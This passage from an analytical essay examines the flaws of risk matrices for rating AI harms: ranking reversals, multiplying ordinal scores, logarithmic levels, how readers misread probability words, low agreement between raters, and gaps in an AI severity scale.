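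Range compression explains the ties. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100 when the scales use tenfold steps. A rating usually covers several cells, so risks with the same rating can differ by even more.

### Frequent nuisances and rare disasters

Ranking errors are most common when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe harms are rare and mild ones are frequent. Cox constructed an example in which a two-by-two matrix does worse than chance. The matrix divides both axes at 0.5, and the probability of each risk equals 0.75 minus its severity.

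A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated Medium because its probability is above the cutoff. Its expected loss is 0.065. A second risk with a probability and severity of 0.375 each is rated Low, but its expected loss is 0.141, more than twice as large.

On this line, the Low risks have severities between 0.25 and 0.5 and expected losses of at least 0.125, while every Medium risk has an expected loss below 0.125. The matrix is therefore wrong whenever it ranks one of these risks above another. Cox called this "worse than useless", since a coin toss would be right half the time.

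Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this kind of correlation in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because risk managers have already made the worst hazards rarer. The medicines chatbot has a similar pattern, with frequent vague answers and rare fatal ones.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's case on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The frequencies ranged from about eight in ten million for the virus HTLV to 90% for Epstein–Barr virus. They gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000 and used logarithmic levels on both axes. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81).

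The matrix nevertheless separated the Low infections from the Medium ones correctly. Epstein–Barr virus, rated Medium, had an expected loss of 90, while the highest value among the Low infections was 3. But the matrix also showed clear range compression, because it gave the same Low rating to infections whose expected losses differed by a factor of about 1,000.

Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after fitting a curve to their data and generating four imaginary infections from it. Two of these were rated Medium, with expected losses of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus was rated Low with an expected loss of 10 on the curve and 3 in the data. The study confirms that reversals can happen on a realistic matrix, but suggests Cox's example is extreme. Twelve infections, whose severities the researchers assigned by judgement, can't show how often reversals happen elsewhere.

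### Small harms that repeat

Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency level. The one-ounce spill gets a medium rating because its severity is negligible, while the ten-pound leak gets a high rating because its severity is marginal or even critical.

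Five ounces an hour comes to 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds. The machine with the lower rating spills more than five times as much fuel as the other.

The error occurs because raters judge severity by a single spill, although the damage adds up, and because the top frequency level has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same frequency level as one. The current edition, MIL-STD-882E, could produce the same reversal, since it rates frequent negligible mishaps as medium risk and frequent marginal ones as serious risk.

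An AI system with millions of users makes such cases likely. If a benefits chatbot gives a wrong answer that costs each claimant $20, the harm per conversation is negligible, but a million claimants who get that answer lose $20 million in total. A company can avoid the error by rating the total loss over a year, or by adding frequency levels at the top of the scale until no plausible risk exceeds them.

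### Multiplying and adding level numbers

Many organisations number their likelihood and severity levels and multiply the two numbers to get a risk score. In the five-by-five matrix in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *General aviation policy framework appendix B*, an almost certain event with very low impact (5 × 1) and a rare event with very high impact (1 × 5) both score 5. On the AI Standards Lab's sample scale, the same calculation gives a score of 5 to both an almost certain inconvenience and an unlikely death.

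Krisper mainly objects that multiplying numbers on an ordinal scale is meaningless, because any other increasing series of numbers would label the levels equally well but give different products. A Wolters Kluwer blog post finds the same mistake in another of the aviation authority's documents. The numbers in that document imply that a remote, hazardous event is twice as risky as an improbable, major one, although nobody had measured the two risks and found that ratio.

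On a logarithmic scale, the level numbers do carry information about size, but multiplication still misuses it. With tenfold steps, the likelihood at level *L* is proportional to 10ᴸ and the severity at level *S* is proportional to 10ˢ. The expected loss is therefore proportional to 10ᴸ × 10ˢ = 10ᴸ⁺ˢ, so it depends on the sum of the two levels. The table compares three cells:

| Likelihood level | Severity level | Relative expected loss | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
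|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The first two cells have the same expected loss. Adding the likelihood and severity ratings gives them the same score, but multiplying gives the first 5 and the second 9. Multiplying also ranks the third cell above the first, although the third has only a tenth of the expected loss. Multiplication therefore favours risks in the middle of the matrix over rare catastrophes, which is a serious bias for an AI developer whose worst scenarios are also its least likely.

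The direction of the numbering also affects the ranking. Some organisations use 1 for the worst level, so the lowest score has the highest priority. Reversing the numbers this way gives the first cell a score of 5 × 1 = 5 and the third a score of 4 × 3 = 12, so the first cell now has priority even though the risks are the same. Adding the numbers instead of multiplying them ranks the first cell above the third in both directions.

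Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from the decision analyst Reidar Bratvold in which reversing the scoring scale alone changed the order of priorities. With ascending scores, "severe losses" had priority over preventing a blowout.

Krisper gives another example of reversal, in which a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. The car has impact level 2 and frequency level 3, for a score of 6. The plane has levels 4 and 1, for a score of 4. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is 26 litres a year. The plane leaks 200 litres a year, so the reversal is worse than he says. Adding the levels instead of multiplying them would give both a 5, which avoids the reversal but ties two risks that differ almost eightfold.

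Adding likelihood and severity scores is sound only if every step on both scales multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The probability levels in MIL-STD-882E don't meet this condition, because level D is much wider than the levels above it. When levels are defined only in words, adding their scores is as arbitrary as multiplying them.

Some organisations give one axis more weight than the other. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence. Wall describes the score as a product, but the numbers in the matrix are weighted sums. For example, an almost certain event with negligible consequences scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. Wall complains that the Army gives no reason for the weights. If each level were ten times the one below it, these weights would mean that making a harm ten times worse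 matters as much as making it about 32 times more likely. An organisation could debate and defend that statement more easily than a weight of 0.6.

At least one AI developer multiplies scores as well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's framework that gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64, using this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

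The reviewers gave the framework 0% for how precisely it defines its risk modelling, because it was unclear how the company scores each part. The formula also lacks a term for the number of people harmed, and it gives a hazard a lower score for being easy to detect, although detection reduces the risk only if somebody can then stop the harm. Krisper also objects to lowering scores for detectability in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method that multiplies a severity rating by factors including detectability.

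### Testing the Australian government's AI matrix

The Australian government's *Risk assessment for use of AI* gives public agencies a five-by-five matrix for deciding how risky a planned use of AI is. In the table below, L stands for Low, M for Medium and H for High:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost certain** | M | M | H | H | H |
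| **Likely** | M | M | M | H | H |
| **Possible** | L | M | M | H | H |
| **Unlikely** | L | L | M | M | H |
| **Rare** | L | L | L | M | M |

Suppose first that the levels on each axis are five equal bands from 0 to 1. The largest expected loss in any Low cell is then 0.16, at the upper corner of Unlikely/Minor (0.4 × 0.4). The smallest expected loss in any High cell is also 0.16, at the lower corner of Unlikely/Severe (0.2 × 0.8). No High risk therefore has a smaller expected loss than a Low one, so the matrix only just meets the condition of weak consistency. It also meets betweenness, because no High cell touches a Low one, even at a corner.

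The matrix does not meet the requirement of consistent colouring. Likely/Moderate and Possible/Major both cover expected losses from 0.24 to 0.48, but the first is Medium and the second is High. Likely/Insignificant is Medium, although no risk in it exceeds the largest risk in a Low cell. The matrix also departs from the colouring in Cox's theorem because four cells along the left column and bottom row are Medium and a cell in the second row from the bottom is High.

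If risks were spread evenly over the 25 cells, about 15% of pairs would consist of one High and one Low risk. Another 35% would have equal ratings, and in about 49% one risk would be Medium and the other High or Low. The 15% is better than the figure of less than 10% in Cox's example, but most comparisons would still be uncertain.

The verdict improves a great deal if each level is ten times the one below. Lines of equal expected loss then run straight along the diagonals, so that all cells with the same sum of levels cover the same range. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 shows how closely the Australian ratings follow those diagonals:

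| Sum of the two levels | Ratings in the matrix |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | All Low |
| 5 and 6 | All Medium |
| 7 | High for Unlikely/Severe and Possible/Major; Medium for Likely/Moderate and Almost certain/Minor |
| 8 to 10 | All High |

Only one diagonal has mixed ratings, and on it the more severe harms get the higher rating. This looks like a deliberate preference for preventing severe harm, which an agency could justify but should explain. Every High risk is now at least ten times as large as any Low risk.

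A matrix with logarithmic axes still misranks some risks. A risk near the top of a Low cell can be almost ten times as large as one near the bottom of a Medium cell. On the mixed diagonal, a Medium risk can be up to 100 times as large as a High one. The Medium rating covers a ten-thousandfold range. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) likewise claims only that logarithmic axes relieve some of the limitations of linear ones.

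Whether a risk matrix is nearly consistent or faulty can depend on the numbers assigned to labels such as "unlikely" and "major". An agency therefore needs to know those numbers, as well as the colours of the cells, to judge the matrix.

### Lowest levels that reach zero

Logarithmic levels help only if the lowest one has a lower limit. If "rare" means anything under 0.01%, it includes events that will almost certainly never happen. A matrix that rates Rare/Severe as Medium then gives that rating to every system for which somebody can imagine a severe harm.

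Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, found this problem in weather forecasting. The UK Met Office's matrix assigns a Yellow Warning to some cells in its bottom row, which is the lowest likelihood level. A paper on the Met Office's method defines that level as anything below 20%, with no lower limit above zero. Applied literally, the matrix would keep the country under a permanent warning, because the likelihood of severe weather always reaches at least the lowest level. In practice, the Met Office avoids this by requiring some small positive likelihood before it issues a warning.

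Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, solve the problem by giving the whole bottom row and left column the lowest rating, as Cox's theorem also requires. This suits a warning service whose lowest likelihood level ends at 10%, but it would be dangerous for an AI company with the same boundary, because a 9% chance of a catastrophe would get the lowest rating. The company could adopt the rule safely if its lowest level covered only likelihoods at which it would tolerate even the worst harm. Otherwise it should set a lower limit for that level and leave risks below the limit out of the matrix.

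The second repair deals with harms that can vary in severity. Suppose a storm has a 9% chance of being moderate, a 9% chance of being severe and a 9% chance of being extreme. Each figure is below the 10% boundary, so a forecaster who rates the three outcomes separately issues no warning. Another storm, which is clearly less threatening, gets a Yellow Warning because it has an 11% chance of being moderate, even though it has no chance of being worse.

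Taggart and Wilke therefore define severity levels as "moderate or greater" and "severe or greater". The forecaster gives a likelihood for each level, marks one cell in each column, and issues the highest warning among the marked cells. The first storm has a 27% chance of being moderate or greater, which is enough for at least a Yellow Warning.

The same method would reduce accident splitting in AI ratings. A rater would estimate the chance that a wrong dose leads to "a hospital stay or worse", then the chance of "permanent disability or worse", and finally the chance of death. The rater would not have to choose one severity level to cover all the possible outcomes, which Cox had pointed out nobody can do objectively when the consequence is uncertain.

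### Thirty papers from the oil industry

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of how engineers use risk matrices. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. From those published in 2000 or later, they kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as a best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30.

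Most of the 30 papers examined coloured their matrices inconsistently. Some red cells, which meant a company must act, represented less risk than some yellow ones. Five papers used descending scores, where a lower number is worse, and the other 25 used ascending scores.

Thomas and his colleagues also changed the boundaries between levels by varying a single multiplier, and found that small changes in the boundaries could lead to large changes in the priority of risks. In a matrix whose top severity level begins at $20 million, a $20 million loss gets the same severity rating as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout.

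To measure how much a matrix distorts the differences between risks, they adapted the "lie factor", which Oil IT Journal credits to Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data. None of the 30 papers gave enough numerical information to calculate it. Outsiders can't calculate it for an AI company's matrix either if the company publishes the matrix without its anchors.

The sample contains only papers that promoted matrices, so it shows what engineers recommended to one another, not how the whole industry works. The researchers also searched for published scientific evidence that matrices improve decisions and found none. According to JPT, they think people who recommend matrices should have to prove that the inconsistencies do no harm.

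### Whether to abandon matrices

Cox advised using risk matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments"; he did not call for abolishing them. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise want ratings to inform decisions but not determine them.

The risk consultant Julian Talbot makes the fullest case for risk matrices in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017). He accepts Cox's criticisms but says that most of the flaws arise only when people use a matrix on its own. He wants each entry to name the consequence, the asset at risk, the source and the event. An entry such as "compromise of sensitive information" could mean industrial espionage or an email sent to the wrong person, so two teams might rate it differently.

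Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, replies to Cox's points one by one. He argues that two-by-two matrices are rare in practice. In his experience, a list of several hundred risks usually shrinks to between 30 and 50 once a team combines related entries, and treating the top ten well deals with most of the next twenty, so it matters little whether a risk is ranked third or fourth. He also says that the international standard ISO 31000 leaves spending decisions to a later step, which partly answers Cox's warning that ratings are a poor guide for allocating resources. In his example, a leaking kitchen pipe is a low risk, but the organisation should still call a plumber because it costs so little.

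These replies work for screening but less well for ranking, because a reversal can keep a risk out of the top ten. In 2017 Talbot wrote that adding or multiplying the levels would give the same practical results. The earlier table shows that this is wrong, and by 2023 he was saying that multiplication sets matrices up to fail. His evidence that matrices work is also thin. He points to the many successful organisations that use them, but those organisations might have done as well or better without them. He also has an interest in the question, because he co-founded a platform that builds risk matrices.

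Krisper would abandon matrices and use numbers throughout. An analyst gives a plausible range for each factor, such as how often a system fails and what a failure costs. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the loss each time. The results form a curve showing the probability of losing more than any given amount. The organisation compares this curve with the losses it is willing to tolerate at each probability.

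Numerical methods keep uncertainty visible. If a team thinks the yearly probability of a harm lies between 0.05% and 5%, its estimate spans three levels on a scale where each level is ten times the one below. A matrix entry normally records only one of them. Krisper admits that numerical methods can't reveal a factor that everyone has forgotten, and that years may pass before anyone finds out whether an estimate was right. Both problems are serious for AI because the systems change faster than evidence about them accumulates.

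Using numbers doesn't remove the need for a value judgement either. Wall simulates the cost of earthquakes over 20 years and then applies a formula for how strongly a decision maker dislikes losses. The decision maker finds the risk significant with one reference point for what counts as a loss, but not with a reference point above about 27.8, even though the simulated costs are the same. Wall argues that the colours of a matrix mean nothing unless the person responsible for the decision has chosen them.

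An AI company can combine the two methods. A matrix is adequate for sorting a long list of risks if the levels are logarithmic and the team checks every severe harm separately, whatever its rating. The team can then give each remaining risk a range for likelihood and a range for severity, and rank the risks by those ranges. If it still wants to show a risk on a matrix, it can mark every cell that the ranges touch.

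## Experiments on how people read and apply the scales

Logarithmic levels prevent many ranking errors, but only if people realise the levels are logarithmic and agree on which level each risk belongs in. Experiments on how people read a finished matrix, or a word such as "unlikely", have mostly tested members of the public. Studies of how people assign levels have tested safety analysts, security researchers and accident investigators.

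### The UK National Risk Register's bands

The largest experiments on reading matrices borrowed their likelihood scale from the UK's register of national emergencies, such as pandemics and power cuts. The current edition is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), and the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows these levels:

| Level | Likelihood | Impact (severity) |
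|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |

Each boundary between likelihood levels is five times the one below. The percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A flood with a 5% chance in five years therefore sits at the same point on the likelihood axis as a cyberattack with a 5% chance in two years, although the flood has about a 1% chance in any one year and the cyberattack about 2.5%. An AI company that rates accidents and deliberate misuse could also use two periods, but it should convert the likelihoods to one period before ranking the risks together.

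The matrix covers only sudden emergencies. The government classifies the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk and assesses it with a separate method.

### Reading a finished matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with members of the UK public. Participants answered questions about two hypothetical flood risks. Eighteen of the questions required them to compare risks, for example to decide which of two had fallen more in likelihood. On a scale where each level is five times as likely as the one below, a drop from level 5 to level 4 removes far more probability than a drop from level 2 to level 1, which is easy to miss if the levels look evenly spaced.

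In the first experiment, 1,426 participants each saw the risks in one of four formats. Average scores out of 18 were 7.21 with a short paragraph of text, 7.20 with a matrix of square cells, 7.60 with a standard matrix, and 7.75 with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end of each axis. Only the last format was a statistically significant improvement on text, and the improvement was small. Participants did much better on eight basic questions, such as naming the likelihood of risk A, with averages between 6.48 and 6.82. Most could find a risk's level but had trouble working out how much larger one risk was than another.

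The second experiment had 1,273 new participants and tested the labels on the levels. Half the versions numbered the levels 1 to 5, and the other half used 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. They also varied whether the definitions of the levels appeared in a separate key or directly on the axes (for text, in the sentences themselves). The average scores out of 18 were:

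| Labels | Definitions | Standard matrix | Matrix with growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate key | 7.60 | 7.40 | 7.23 |
| 1 to 5 | On the axes | 7.84 | 8.36 | 7.09 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate key | 10.32 | 10.10 | 10.91 |
| 1 to 625 | On the axes | 10.86 | 11.05 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the overall average score from 7.61 to 10.39. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which participants could read almost directly off the new labels. Much of the advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues removed those questions. The labels also helped people who had no matrix, so the improvement came from the numbers rather than the grid.

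The other changes had weaker effects. The matrix with growing cells did not significantly outperform the standard one in either experiment. Putting the definitions on the axes made no significant difference overall, although it seemed to slightly help readers of a matrix and to hinder readers of text, where the definitions made the sentences longer.

An AI company with tenfold levels could label them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Multiplying these labels would also give a score proportional to expected loss. As with adding scores, this works only if the steps are equal multiples. Sutherland and colleagues describe the register's impact scale as ordinal, but gave it fivefold labels in the experiment. On a real severity scale, labels of 5 for first aid and 625 for death would imply that one death is as bad as 125 cases of first aid, and few organisations have made that judgement.

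Experienced users may benefit less. In the first experiment, the format made no difference to participants who already knew risk matrices, though they were too few to rule out an effect. More participants preferred the 1-to-5 labels (42%) than the fivefold ones (35%), but those who had used the fivefold labels during the experiment liked both about equally.

Sutherland and colleagues also asked participants whether a city should spend money to lower a flood's likelihood or its impact by one level, at the same cost. On a scale from −1 (always likelihood) to 1 (always impact), the average in the first experiment was 0.09, meaning people chose impact about 54.5% of the time. The shape of the cells didn't change this preference. If both axes have fivefold steps, either choice cuts expected loss by the same factor, so the preference is a mild dislike of severe harm and not a mistake. It gives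 only weak support to a matrix that puts heavy extra weight on severity.

### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Many matrices label their likelihood levels with words. The best-known experiments on how people interpret such words use reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The IPCC attaches a numerical range to each likelihood term, so "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

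In 2009 David Budescu and two colleagues asked 223 people what probabilities the IPCC's authors had in mind when writing a set of sentences. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *Never Say “Not”* (2011). The table gives the average best estimates.

| What participants saw | "Very unlikely" (below 10%) | "Very likely" (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 34.8% | 80.9% |
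| Words, with a table of the official ranges | 31.4% | 81.6% |
| Official range printed in the sentence | 29.8% | 82.8% |
| Narrower range printed in the sentence | 22.5% | 85.6% |

Participants could see the official range, yet their average estimate for "very unlikely" was about three times its upper limit. A quarter of participants gave "very likely" a best estimate below 70%. In three of the four groups, about a quarter thought "very unlikely" could mean a probability above 80%. Double negatives may explain some of these high answers, since one sentence called it very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". A participant who overlooked the "not" would have given a high number.

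A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, readers understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Printing the range beside the word brought readers closer to the official meaning, narrowed the spread of their answers and made the terms more alike across languages. Average consistency with the IPCC's ranges rose from 27% to 40% (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). Participants given only a link to the official table opened it about one time in eight.

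The IPCC's ranges cause some of the confusion because they overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes everything that is "very likely". Budescu recommends ranges that don't overlap and that match how people ordinarily use the words.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 members of the public, using the separate ranges that US intelligence agencies assign to probability words. They asked each participant for the lowest and highest probability a word could mean, then measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. For example, a participant might think "very unlikely" means 1% to 15%, while the official range is 5% to 20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points out of the 19 they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

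The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word, 39% with a link to a table, and 40% with a pop-up note. Fewer than half of the participants given the link or pop-up said they used it or were recorded using it. An AI company should therefore print the range beside every level on the rating form, because many raters won't look up definitions in an appendix.

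Negative words caused more disagreement than positive ones. The standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This matters for risk matrices because the lower half of a likelihood scale usually consists of negative words, and severe AI harms often belong there. A designer could replace the words with a numerical range, such as "0.01% to 0.1% per year". Giving both ends of the range is worthwhile, since Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read "0–33%" with less distortion than "< 33%".

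The severity of an outcome can also change what a likelihood word means. *Lost in Translation?* cites earlier experiments in which people gave the same word a higher probability when it described a very bad outcome than when it described a neutral one. According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people's choice of a probability word also depends on how large the event could be. A rater might therefore call a fatal dosage error "possible" and an equally probable spelling mistake "unlikely", and the matrix would then count severity on both axes.

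### How far trained raters agree

Carvalho and Melo, in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, asked 44 analysts to rate six risks in an airbag factory, including noise, falls and being hit by a forklift truck. The analysts all knew matrix methods from theory or practice, and they received the same descriptions, pictures, videos and measurements, so differences in information can't explain their disagreements. Each analyst used four methods: two simple matrices and two that also included factors such as exposure or the number of people affected.

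Carvalho and Melo measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this study, values below 0.6 counted as low. Alpha was between 0 and 0.3 for the final risk level. It was somewhat higher for the severity scales, at 0.25 to 0.5, and slightly lower than that for the likelihood scales. Analysts with practical experience agreed with each other no more than those without it.

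Five months later, 39 of the analysts rated the same risks again. Agreement between their old and new ratings was higher than agreement between different people, but still mostly low, with alphas for the risk level between 0.2 and 0.6. A lower rating after a few months therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the risk has fallen.

In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg also found that raters agreed more on severity than on likelihood. Fourteen researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated 23 threats to a fictional company's payment software. The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the threats rather than between the raters. With ordinary written descriptions of the threats, the 95% confidence interval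 for the single-rater correlation was 0.22 to 0.55 for severity and 0.04 to 0.23 for likelihood.

Averaging all fourteen raters' scores raised these intervals to 0.79–0.94 for severity and 0.38–0.81 for likelihood. One person's likelihood rating is therefore a poor basis for a decision, even when that person works in a related field.

Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to judge the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of twelve real events. The investigators' agreement was low to moderate.

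IRSST, a workplace safety research institute in Quebec, tested scales for rating the dangers of industrial machines. The participants, mainly from industry, reached a solid consensus on severity even when the definitions of the levels were flawed. In *Risk assessment in safety of machinery*, a paper from the same research programme, Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018) identify the probability of harm as the problematic part of the risk estimate.

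One plausible reason for the gap is that most people can picture a crushed hand, while estimating its likelihood requires assumptions about how often workers reach into the machine and how quickly they react. People rating AI risks may find severity harder to judge, because a discriminatory hiring decision or a leak of private messages has no equivalent of the familiar steps from first aid to hospital to death.

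### Whether written anchors and training help

Numerical anchors alone don't guarantee agreement. The Swedish raters chose likelihoods for the coming year from percentage bands and rated severity on a plain scale from 1 to 5, yet they agreed less on likelihood than on severity. However, they put 79% of their likelihood answers in the two lowest levels, which covered everything up to 5%, so the scale hardly separated one threat from another. Narrower levels below 1% might have revealed more agreement or more disagreement. Likelihood and severity are also different quantities, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the bands.

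Rules for choosing a level look more promising. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) wrote rules for rating hazards in automated vehicles, where engineers use the car standard ISO 26262. They adjusted the rules after experiments and found that the ratings varied less. They warn that the rules must be exhaustive or sufficiently explained, because raters will fill any gap with their own interpretation.

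This study comes closest to AI, but vehicles have a narrower range of uses than a general chatbot. For the medicines chatbot, a team would need rules on whether to count wrong answers or poisonings, whether to include errors that a pharmacist catches, and which users to consider. The team would have to add rules when people began using the chatbot in new ways.

Training can greatly improve agreement between raters when they can check their answers against a text. In *Effect of standardized training*, pairs of inexperienced raters judged whether medical trials had sources of bias. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.38 after minimal training and from 0.93 to 1.00 after standardised training. Training would probably help less with rating the likelihood of AI risks, because raters often have no document that contains the answer.

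Using fewer levels is a less promising way to improve agreement. In *German-language adaptation of the Bereavement Risk Assessment Tool (BRAT)*, 55 health and social care professionals rated the risks facing bereaved people on five levels, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.580. Alpha fell to 0.545 when the researchers merged the ratings into three levels. The tool isn't a risk matrix, and the raters might have answered differently if they had seen only three levels, but the result doesn't support giving up detail to improve agreement.

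Ratings also depend on the tool used. Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012) applied 31 tools for estimating machine risks to the same 20 hazardous situations and got different results. Two AI companies with different matrices could therefore report different ratings for the same risk, even if their raters agreed on all the facts.

An AI company can test its own scales with little effort before using them. Several raters independently rate the same ten or twenty scenarios, and the team compares their likelihood and severity levels separately. If two raters disagree about the dosage chatbot's likelihood, they may find that one rated it per conversation and the other per year. The team then rewrites the definition and tests it on new scenarios. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the ratings correct, because raters who follow the same rule can all make the same mistake. Karlzén and colleagues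 used agreement only as a substitute for accuracy, which they could not measure.

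## Severity scales written for AI harms

Discrimination, leaks of private messages and election interference have no familiar levels of severity, as injuries do. Anyone writing a severity scale for AI has to invent these levels, then decide how bad each one is compared with an injury or a financial loss.

### Ten kinds of harm on five levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, contains one of the most detailed severity scales for AI harms. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, from toxic content to new weapons, and needed a single scale to compare the answers. They adapted earlier scales by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and by the researcher Simon Mylius. Their scale describes five levels of severity for each of ten kinds of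 harm. The table shows five of these kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Discrimination | Democracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Negligible** | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or "noticeable bias" | None, or minor violations | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| **2: Minor** | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | "Clear to systemic" | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
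| **3: Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | "Widespread to institutionalized" | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| **4: Severe** | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
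| **5: Catastrophic** | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance, or the end of privacy everywhere |

The other five are damage to infrastructure, to property and to the environment, toxic or malicious content, and violations of human or civil rights.

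A single risk can cause several kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, explains that experts had to rate such a risk at the highest level that any of those harms reached. Suppose a chatbot leaks the medical records of 500 patients and its owner pays $3 million in compensation. The leak rates as minor and the financial loss as substantial, so the overall harm counts as substantial. Experts could also express uncertainty by dividing 100 points among the five severity levels.

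The ten kinds of harm did not cover all 24 risks in the survey. One exception was the welfare of AI systems, included in case some of them can suffer. The researchers told experts to rate it using the human rights column and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", which several experts found difficult. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers that its low ratings did not mean it was unimportant. The same caution applies when a company gives a low rating to a harm its scale doesn't describe.

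### A $50 billion loss that fits no level

In the first draft of the rubric, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud considered this figure too low compared with the other levels. Some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more. The researchers therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. As they acknowledge, a $50 billion loss now falls between the two levels. The property damage column has the same gap.

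They decided against a sixth level because they thought it would burden the experts more than it would improve the answers. Extending "severe" to $100 billion would have been a simpler fix. That level would then cover a wide, thousandfold range of losses, but it already covers a ten-thousandfold range of casualties, from 100 to 1 million.

The gap affects plausible estimates. One expert on the panel thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. The yearly figure of $20 billion falls in the gap and has no severity level, while the same losses over the survey's five-year period total $100 billion, which is classed as catastrophic. The five-year total is the more natural reading of the survey question, but the table of levels gives no period for its dollar amounts.

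The column for human and civil rights, which the table above omits, has a less obvious problem. Both "minor" and "substantial" violations affect "thousands" of people, while "severe" ones affect hundreds of thousands to millions. A violation that affects 50,000 people does not clearly fit any of these levels. A team can find such faults by reading down each column and checking that each level begins where the last one ends.

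### Whether the anchors in one row match

A shared scale also assumes that all the entries in a row are about equally bad. The researchers admit that theirs may not be. They suggest, for example, that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million at which its level, "catastrophic", begins. An expert who agrees cannot express the difference, because the scale has no higher level.

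The severity boundaries also imply an exchange rate between deaths and money, although the researchers didn't set out to choose one. The table below shows each level's lowest loss divided by its lowest number of casualties, counting casualties as deaths.

| Level | Fewest deaths | Smallest loss | Loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
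| Catastrophic, first draft | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Catastrophic, final version | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

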